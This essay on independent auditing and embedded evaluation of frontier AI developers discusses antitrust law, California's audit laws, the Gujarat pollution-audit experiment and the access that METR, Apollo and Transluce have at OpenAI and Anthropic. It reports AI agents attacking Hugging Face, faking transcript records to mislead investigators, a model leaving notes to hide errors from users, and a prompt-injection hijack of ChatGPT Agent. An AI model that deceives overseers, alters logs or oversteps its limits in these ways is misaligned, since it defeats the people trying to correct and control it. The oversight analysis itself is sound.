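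Frontier developers share some of this fear, since the attack on Hugging Face brought scrutiny to the whole industry. But nuclear plants in different regions had little reason to compete for customers, whereas a developer that delays a model can lose business within weeks. The nuclear institute was also backed by a public regulator. The institute had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the problems fixed, and in 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after operators slept on duty.

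### Foreign developers

Hassabis wants the rules to apply to every frontier model, wherever it was made. Once review became compulsory, the US government could keep an unreviewed Chinese model off the American market. Similarly, a foreign broker that seeks American customers generally has to follow American rules.

This gives the body little leverage over a developer that publishes its weights for free. TechCentral reports that Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, believes broad access makes AI safer and released his latest model as open source. An American law could bar cloud companies from hosting an unreviewed model, which would make it harder to use at scale, but people could still run it on their own machines.

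A foreign developer might also doubt that an American body would treat it fairly. TechCentral notes that the framework gives African governments no say in which models reach their markets. An international board might gain more trust, but SAFA may have to start without even some large American developers, such as Meta.

### Would antitrust law allow it?

Competitors in the United States can usually write safety standards, develop tests and share accident reports together, as long as they don't use this work to shut out rivals. The Supreme Court case *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) shows the danger. Makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of an influential safety code, so they recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote it and vote against plastic. The association rejected plastic pipe by 394 votes to 390, and a plastic-pipe maker sued and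 won.

Developers of closed models could similarly vote for a standard that no open-weight model could meet. Such a standard might be justified, because users can remove an open model's safeguards, but a court would ask whether the process was fair. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes a related complaint about Amodei's legislative proposals. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he calls them "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs more easily than small ones. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models partly addresses this complaint, but it wouldn't help a small company trying to reach the frontier.

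An agreement to slow down carries much more legal risk. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Frontier developers that agreed to delay their models would be making a similar argument. OpenAI's thresholds might face the same objection, because they would restrict what competitors may build as well as how they test it.

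Public supervision can make such coordination lawful. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to an outside dealer without giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against the exchange, partly because the SEC had no power to review that kind of decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court allowed the exchange's members to fix their commissions because the SEC actively supervised the rates. Without a public supervisor, SAFA would lack the strongest legal protection that FINRA's model offers.

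The companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department would state whether it intended to challenge a specific plan. This would reduce the legal risk, but states and private companies could still sue. Congress could give firmer protection by exempting narrowly defined safety agreements from antitrust law and requiring a public agency to approve each one.

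Competitors may also lobby together for a law that restricts all of them, since antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to government. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore ask Congress to impose a pause that they couldn't safely arrange among themselves.

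## Could private auditors do the reviewing?

The companies planning SAFA want it to set qualifications for auditors. A government could instead set those qualifications and decide what result the auditors must achieve. The auditors would still be private organisations paid by the developers.

### A market in regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gives the fullest plan of this kind, building on the earlier *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Gillian Hadfield works at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the auditors' customers.

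In a *regulatory market*, the government chooses an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators, which can be companies or nonprofits, work out how to achieve it. Each needs a government licence, and every developer must hire a licensed regulator. Developers can compare prices and switch regulators.

These private regulators would have more power than ordinary auditors because their contracts with developers, backed by the government, would let them set requirements and collect fines. A regulator of self-driving cars, for example, could demand continuous data from the cars and use its own AI to look for dangerous driving.

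Hadfield and Clark think this would solve two problems. Governments rarely have the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and they struggle to hire people who have it. Industry bodies have the skill, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk the public should accept for faster progress. A market would also give investors a reason to pay for better ways of testing AI, because a regulator with a cheaper method could win more customers.

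Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark reply that licensed regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because each would have to achieve the government's outcome to keep its licence. The government would check on them and could suspend a licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it. This is a good answer if officials can measure the outcome, as they can with car crashes, which they can count and trace to the regulator responsible.

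Frontier AI is harder, as the paper's own example shows. Suppose a government wants to stop people from using frontier models to make biological weapons. It first announces a date by which every developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A group of experts then decides which companies to license. A company's work should justify "high confidence" that terrorists couldn't use the model to get much closer to a weapon. The experts judge what counts as high confidence, re-examine the companies often, and replace this general standard with more specific measures as they learn.

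Nobody can count the attacks that good red-teaming prevents, so the experts would mostly judge the companies' methods. The government would then need much of the technical skill that the market was supposed to supply.

A certificate could also be valid in several countries. If Canada and Japan both license the same regulator, a developer could satisfy both governments by hiring it, even if their targets differ. That would be cheaper than dealing with a separate agency in each country, and each government would keep control of its own rules.

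### When there are only five customers

Hadfield and Clark admit that a market in regulators may not work if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. The United States has five frontier developers, which is not many more.

Suppose an auditor has *n* clients that all pay the same fee, and it finds a serious problem at one of them. If it reports the problem, that client leaves and the auditor keeps *n* − 1 fees. If it hides the problem, it keeps all *n* fees unless the government finds out and revokes its licence, in which case it loses everything. If the chance of this is *q*, the auditor can expect to keep *n*(1 − *q*) fees. Honesty pays better when:

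*q* > 1/*n*

If telling the truth would lose an auditor one of its 100 clients, it still has a financial reason to be honest as long as lying carries more than a 1% chance of losing its licence. With five clients, that chance must be above 20%, and with two, above 50%. An auditor with a single client would lose all its income by telling the truth, so the threat to its licence can't make honesty more profitable than lying.

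The calculation leaves out fines, lawsuits and professional pride, which all encourage honesty. Auditors could also take on other customers, such as banks that use AI. But competition makes the problem worse, because several auditors sharing five frontier developers would have only one or two each as clients. Hadfield and Clark suggest capping each regulator's market share so that developers always have an alternative, which would have the same effect.

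Even having many clients does not guarantee an auditor's independence. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had thousands of clients when it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Enron was a small part of Andersen's worldwide business but a very important client for the office that handled it.

Hadfield and Clark offer as warnings two other cases in which, they conclude, the government failed to supervise the companies doing the checking. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies judged the safety of investments without formal government oversight, and the law shielded them from liability for their errors. The FAA had too little money to supervise the certification work it left to Boeing.

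They argue that a market could make the government's job easier, because it might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. But at the frontier, a government that licensed five regulators to oversee five developers would have as many organisations to supervise as before.

### How thorough is an audit?

In May 2026 Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Trump and Biden White Houses respectively on AI, called for compulsory audits of frontier developers. But an audit can be anything from reading a company's documents for a week to working inside it all year, so a law that just requires an audit might achieve very little.

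*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, much as outside testers do today. At the fourth, they check continuously and use methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The higher levels require much more access to the company. The paper also proposes auditing the whole organisation instead of a single model. This would have been useful in 2026, when many of the failures came from poor monitoring and badly configured tests.

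Levels of audit thoroughness would let lawmakers specify how much checking they want and help investors and insurers judge how much to rely on a clean report. If a law requires only an audit, the cheapest acceptable one has an advantage, so requiring a particular level would make it harder for auditors to win business by doing less. But even a very thorough audit may miss a danger that nobody knows how to test for.

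### California's two audit laws

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the better known one, SB 813. The AI policy group Fathom sponsored it, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the senator's office calls it the first framework of its kind in the country.

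SB 813 creates the *independent verification organisation* (IVO), an auditor that the state has designated as an expert in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply and what they must show. The agency must consider their technical skill, their methods and their independence from the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, taking account of misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and weak cybersecurity.

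This looks like a regulatory market with licensing but no compulsion. The law states that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. A developer can pay the IVO that assesses it, at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The state also doesn't set any outcome that a model has to meet. The final law omits the state commission on AI safety that earlier drafts would have created. It also omits the audits against an "advanced safety standard" that one version provided for, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis.

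An audit also doesn't give a developer much in return. It isn't a permit, and the state will publish a notice that its criteria don't amount to an endorsement of any model. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that an auditor examined it under a recognised standard. This doesn't settle the case, but it could help to show that the developer had been careful. Under an early version of the bill, certification would have given developers a defence against some injury claims. Dropping that protection removed the strongest incentive to hire an IVO, but it also prevented developers from buying legal protection from an auditor they had chosen.

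The public may not learn much from these audits either. IVOs must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on their methods, governance and funding, but the law doesn't require them to include what they found at any particular developer.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors who check the controls that state law requires of AI systems. They must register with the state from 1 January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, an auditor has to describe its services and procedures and pay a fee, but it doesn't have to pass an examination.

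To register, an auditor has to describe its services and procedures and pay a fee, but it doesn't have to pass an examination, so registration isn't a test of quality.

AB 1405 has some useful rules on independence. Auditors can't check their own work, and they can't assign someone to audit a subject that person was responsible for at the company in the past 12 months. They also can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft banned auditors from joining the company for a year afterwards, but the final law lets them move as soon as they finish. The law also doesn't count being paid by the company as a conflict of interest.

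The auditor gives its report to the company and must keep its records for ten years. If someone reports misconduct, the agency can investigate and, after giving the auditor a chance to respond, remove it from the registry, which would end its business in this kind of audit. But the process starts with a complaint, and few people outside the company will have seen the report, so complaints may have to come from employees. The law protects auditors' staff who make them.

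At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that AB 1405 was premature because AI auditing had no objective standards yet. The final text partly allows for this, since it directs auditors to follow recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), the state agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5–10 million a year to run.

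### Illinois, New York and the White House accord

Illinois went further than California with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. California's IVOs would be natural candidates to do these audits, although California may not publish its criteria until the start of 2028. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor.

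The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promise faces embarrassment more than punishment. In early December, the deadlines for hiring an auditor and for setting minimum standards for internal controls were both still ahead. OpenAI's proposed capability thresholds would at least give an auditor something definite to check.

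Board committees could make audits more independent if their members don't answer to the executives. In listed American companies, a committee of independent directors must hire and oversee the financial auditor, so the managers who prepared the accounts don't choose who checks them. But the company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator.

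The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors had to be certified and to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

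Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
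- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also repeated readings at some of them to compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups.

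Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Firms that audited plants in both groups at the same time reported more honestly under the new rules. This is strong evidence that the incentives made the difference, rather than the new system attracting more honest firms.

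The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

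Duflo and colleagues couldn't measure how much each new rule contributed, because they introduced most of the rules together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomly assign it separately. They think each rule depended on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would attract business despite the repeat readings. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a bribe.

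Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also attributes the reform to the experiment.

### Would Gujarat's rules work for AI?

The table compares Gujarat's two systems with the AI schemes whose payment rules are clearest.

| Scheme | Must the company have an audit? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Does anyone routinely repeat the checks? |
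|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Yes | The plant | The plant | No |
| Gujarat, experiment | Yes | Random draw | Central pool | Yes, 20% of readings |
| Regulatory market | Yes | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The government checks outcomes |
| California's SB 813 | No | The developer | Usually the developer | Not required |
| California's AB 1405 | Only if another law requires it | The company | Usually the company | No, the agency responds to complaints |
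| White House accord | Voluntary promise | The company | The company | None announced |

None of the AI schemes assigns auditors at random, pays them from a central pool or gives them bonuses for accuracy. California's rules on registration, conflicts of interest and removal resemble the safeguards that failed in Gujarat, which is a good reason not to rely on those safeguards alone. AI auditors may still report honestly, since a false report could ruin a firm that also hopes to work for banks and governments.

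Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries, but the incentive they studied also exists outside factories. They cite research on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

A central pool should be the easiest feature to copy. If an audit cost $20 million a year, an invented but generous figure, auditing all five American frontier developers would cost $100 million, or 0.2% of what OpenAI alone has committed to spend on compute in 2026. A compulsory levy could raise the money without letting any developer threaten to take its business elsewhere.

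Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms. Far fewer organisations can examine a frontier model, and some may already work for the developer or one of its rivals. A public body could exclude firms with conflicts before making the draw. A new auditor also needs time to understand a company's systems, which an assignment of two or three years would allow. A random draw would also protect developers from a government that wanted to choose a hostile auditor for a company it disliked.

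The usefulness of repeat checks depends on what the auditor is measuring. If two engineers sample the same chimney, they should get similar readings, so a large difference suggests carelessness or fraud. But teams that try to make a model misbehave may honestly reach different conclusions. An accuracy bonus based on such tests could reward auditors for agreeing with each other instead of finding something new.

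A second auditor could more easily confirm simple facts, such as whether a monitoring system was on. With only five audits a year, checking one in five would leave four developers' audits unchecked, so it would be better to repeat a sample of the checks at every company.

Honest reports would then need to reach someone who could act on them. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten, so owners had reason to fear a bad report. AB 1405 doesn't require the auditor to give its report to anyone but the company, which could ignore a serious problem described in it.

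## How much can outside reviewers see inside the companies?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a well-paid, independent auditor can only judge the evidence it sees. With *black-box* access, a reviewer can only send a model questions and read the answers. Most audits of leading models at the time had relied on this kind of access. *White-box* access adds the model's weights and internal activity. *Outside-the-box* access adds information about how the company built the model and uses it, such as code, training data, documents and the results of its own tests.

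### What each kind of access can prove

Anyone with an account can question the public version of a model, but harmless answers don't prove that it is safe. A reviewer can't tell from the answers why the model behaved well. A refusal to discuss nerve agents might come from the model's training or from a separate filter that screens the question first, and the two fail in different ways. The model may also have detected the test and behaved better because of it.

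A reviewer who has a version of the model without safeguards, like the one Anthropic used for its biology tests, can check a developer's claim that the model couldn't help a novice make a biological weapon even if someone got past the safeguards. But if the model performs poorly, that might mean the reviewer prompted it badly or the model deliberately underperformed.

Access to the weights makes the search for failures much more thorough. Suppose a reviewer wants a 20-word prompt that gets around the model's refusals, and can choose each word from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about a million ways to change a single word (20 × 50,000). A reviewer who can only send prompts has to try these changes one at a time. With the weights, the reviewer can estimate the effect of every change in a single calculation, then try only the most promising ones. The reviewer can also retrain the model slightly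 to bring out hidden abilities, or look for signs of deception in its internal activity. But nobody can yet read a large model's internals well enough to certify that it is harmless.

Training data can show whether the developer coached the model for a safety test. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gives the example of testing whether a model resists shutdown, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

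Many safety claims, however, concern the company rather than the model. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks depend on whether the company's monitoring covers every use of a model and on what staff do after an alert. Questioning the model would not have revealed that OpenAI had left its monitoring system off, but a reviewer could have learned this from an engineer or a settings file. To check such claims, reviewers need access to company records and code, and to people who can explain them.

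Deeper access creates more opportunities for leaks, so companies have a fair reason to be careful. Casper and colleagues suggest reducing the risk with contracts and secure rooms on company premises, where reviewers can study a model's weights without taking a copy away.

### Government testing by agreement

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both test frontier models before and after release under voluntary agreements. No law requires a developer to give either body a model, and neither can block a release.

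Developers have nevertheless given outside reviewers more access than the public gets. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and private testers, and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. OpenAI says it has supported independent testing before release since GPT-4.

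The institutes have found real faults, some of which OpenAI described in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). The American testers found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with a trick that takes over the agent's instructions could have gained control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The British testers, who had versions with some safeguards removed, sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around its protections against biological misuse.

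This is good evidence that government testers can be useful without legal powers, at least when the company wants to fix the fault as much as they do. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if the testers found something that should delay a profitable release. But the British institute publicly reported Mythos 5's unauthorised actions on the internet in August, so it is willing to publish bad news about a company whose cooperation it needs.

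### METR's first reviews of company records

Before it investigated the Hugging Face attack, the nonprofit METR had already begun to review more than finished models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company shared its most capable internal models, including their raw *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. The companies also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their secrets METR could include in the public report.

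Reviewers with this kind of access can challenge a company's conclusions. Anthropic published a report on the risk that AI would automate AI research, based partly on a survey of how its own staff used its models. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, the wording of its questions and people's difficulty in judging how much AI speeds up their work.

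METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence and that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep it unpublished.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack went further, because it examined something that had already gone wrong. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July. After they asked how OpenAI had put the data together and pointed out that it was incomplete, OpenAI had them back for two days in early August and two in mid-August.

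METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the main evidence as more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought. If the three investigators had read the transcripts themselves during eight-hour days on site, they would have had less than seven minutes for each and no time for the messages. The transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents.

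Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of free use of its models, with unusually high rate limits, so they evidently relied on the company's own models to study its failure. That is tolerable if the models are merely unreliable, but if models ever cooperated to protect each other, the method could fail when it was most needed.

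The agents had also successfully faked parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command. All the fakes the investigators found were small, but reviewers now have to worry that AI agents might alter the records under review.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. METR says it covered 26 June to 13 July, a longer period than Fortune reported, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI handled the affair. The investigators also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. So although they could explain in detail how the agents behaved, they couldn't judge whether the company had responded competently.

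OpenAI could remove any unpublished information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100. But the investigators said they had noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They learned a lot for the short time they had, including what the agents had been trying to get from Hugging Face.

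### The September pledges

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its models, records or staff. In his September essay, Amodei promised to bring such evaluators into Anthropic and give them desks, badges and access to its training and safety procedures. Tom Ough's *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (2026) reports that Amodei also promised to let them publish their main findings without editorial control from Anthropic, including findings about what they were not allowed to see. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and spoke of "employee-like access".

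In October, METR proposed that outside assessments of unreleased models include a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, to establish the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. It wanted to examine the company's internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. Mother Jones quotes METR's view that outsiders would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools.

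### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic began to keep its promise on 15 October, when it gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR staff can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without its approval.

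Anthropic can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that METR can describe in general terms what it removed and say whether it agreed with the removals. Anthropic also encourages its staff to speak to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

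Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can study that information and publish their own conclusions.

Only METR has this much access so far. Anthropic has three levels of outside review. Evaluators at the middle level see less than METR but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's permission. At the lowest level, the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

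Six people are very few for this job, since each would have to keep up with the work of nearly 900 Anthropic employees. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators keep in large banks, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners and established procedures. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. METR has at least begun to publish, and on 5 November it released an assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

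### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside models. OpenAI said the assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needed. It linked the work to its promises under the White House accord.

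Apollo will study *subversion*, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the training or controls that keep it or its successors within human limits. It will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. This work is somewhat urgent because OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol left notes during training advising future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

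METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the review was narrower than METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed to a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but have not agreed on its scope.

Transluce will judge whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough. It will see at least one model that only OpenAI staff use, raw chains of thought, many old transcripts, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. Goodfire will use its tools to monitor training runs and find faults, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

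The table compares these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Reviewer and company | Scope | Duration | Access to staff | Right to publish | Company's right to redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo at OpenAI | Subversion in training, tests and internal use | Four months | Staff chosen by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
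| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Own report, but no results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other unpublished information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Unclear | Unclear | Will share some findings | Unclear |
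| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No end date announced | Staff encouraged to talk freely | Without prior approval | A few narrow categories |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. If the two disagree, Transluce can complain to OpenAI's executives first or go straight to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

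This means the most sensitive findings go to a committee that can halt a release. But the committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation, and the public will see nothing about internal-only models. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal-only.

### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff message each other. Outsiders often learn what to look for from such conversations.

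The rules for talking to staff could also discourage employees from sharing bad news. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from approved staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. For example, if an engineer says a monitoring system was off for a week, but Apollo can't find this in the logs and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can't publish the claim, though it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

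Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He thinks Goodfire's task looks a lot like contract work. He also reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give other employees a reason to say as little as possible to outsiders. All three researchers see the new agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says none of the colleagues he asked had a good answer for why OpenAI was still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had promised much more.

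OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors are getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing.

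That is a reasonable defence of a trial run, since six weeks is enough to find weaknesses in a set of tests. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also cover how test results influence decisions to release a model. The defence is a weaker answer to people who remember the pledge, because Anthropic gave METR much wider access a month earlier without waiting for an industry standard.

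Apollo negotiated one important protection, the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Apollo may already be using this right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". This is a single report from a minor outlet. If the report is right, Apollo may be unable to reach a firm conclusion about the question it came to answer, but readers will know why.

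### Access by right and access by consent

Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets FDA inspectors enter a drug factory at any reasonable time and examine its records on prescription drugs, without negotiating access first. Refusing them is a crime. If an owner delays or limits an inspection, the law treats the factory's drugs as adulterated, so the company can't legally sell them. Federal rules also require the sponsor of a clinical trial to let FDA officials see and copy the trial's records.

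The FDA also has to keep trade secrets confidential, but it can refuse a drug because of evidence it isn't allowed to publish. METR, Apollo and Transluce can't block a model, so their main power over a company is to tell the public what they found, and every redaction reduces that power.

Needing a company's consent also affects how reviewers behave. METR disclosed that its investigators had worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It said this worry influenced their judgement while they drafted the report and negotiated redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. The investigators were unpaid and had a reputation for independence, but evaluators who take no money still want companies to let them back in, much as the auditors in Gujarat wanted to be hired again.

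A company can also choose when it is reviewed. It can invite reviewers after it has fixed the worst problems, or end the arrangement when they start asking about something new. A company with more to hide can invite nobody, so the companies that most need an inspection may be the least likely to have one.

The European Union has gone furthest towards a legal right of access to frontier models. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code. But the Act exempts research before release, so the Commission might not be able to examine a model that never leaves the company.

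A legal right to information doesn't guarantee good access either, judging by California's complaint about how OpenAI answered its subpoenas. Section 704 also excludes most financial and personnel records. At Anthropic, METR's staff can work beside the people they are assessing and hear about problems nobody has written down, which an inspector on a short visit might miss. A law could preserve that advantage by requiring every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators on similar terms and letting a public agency decide when they leave.
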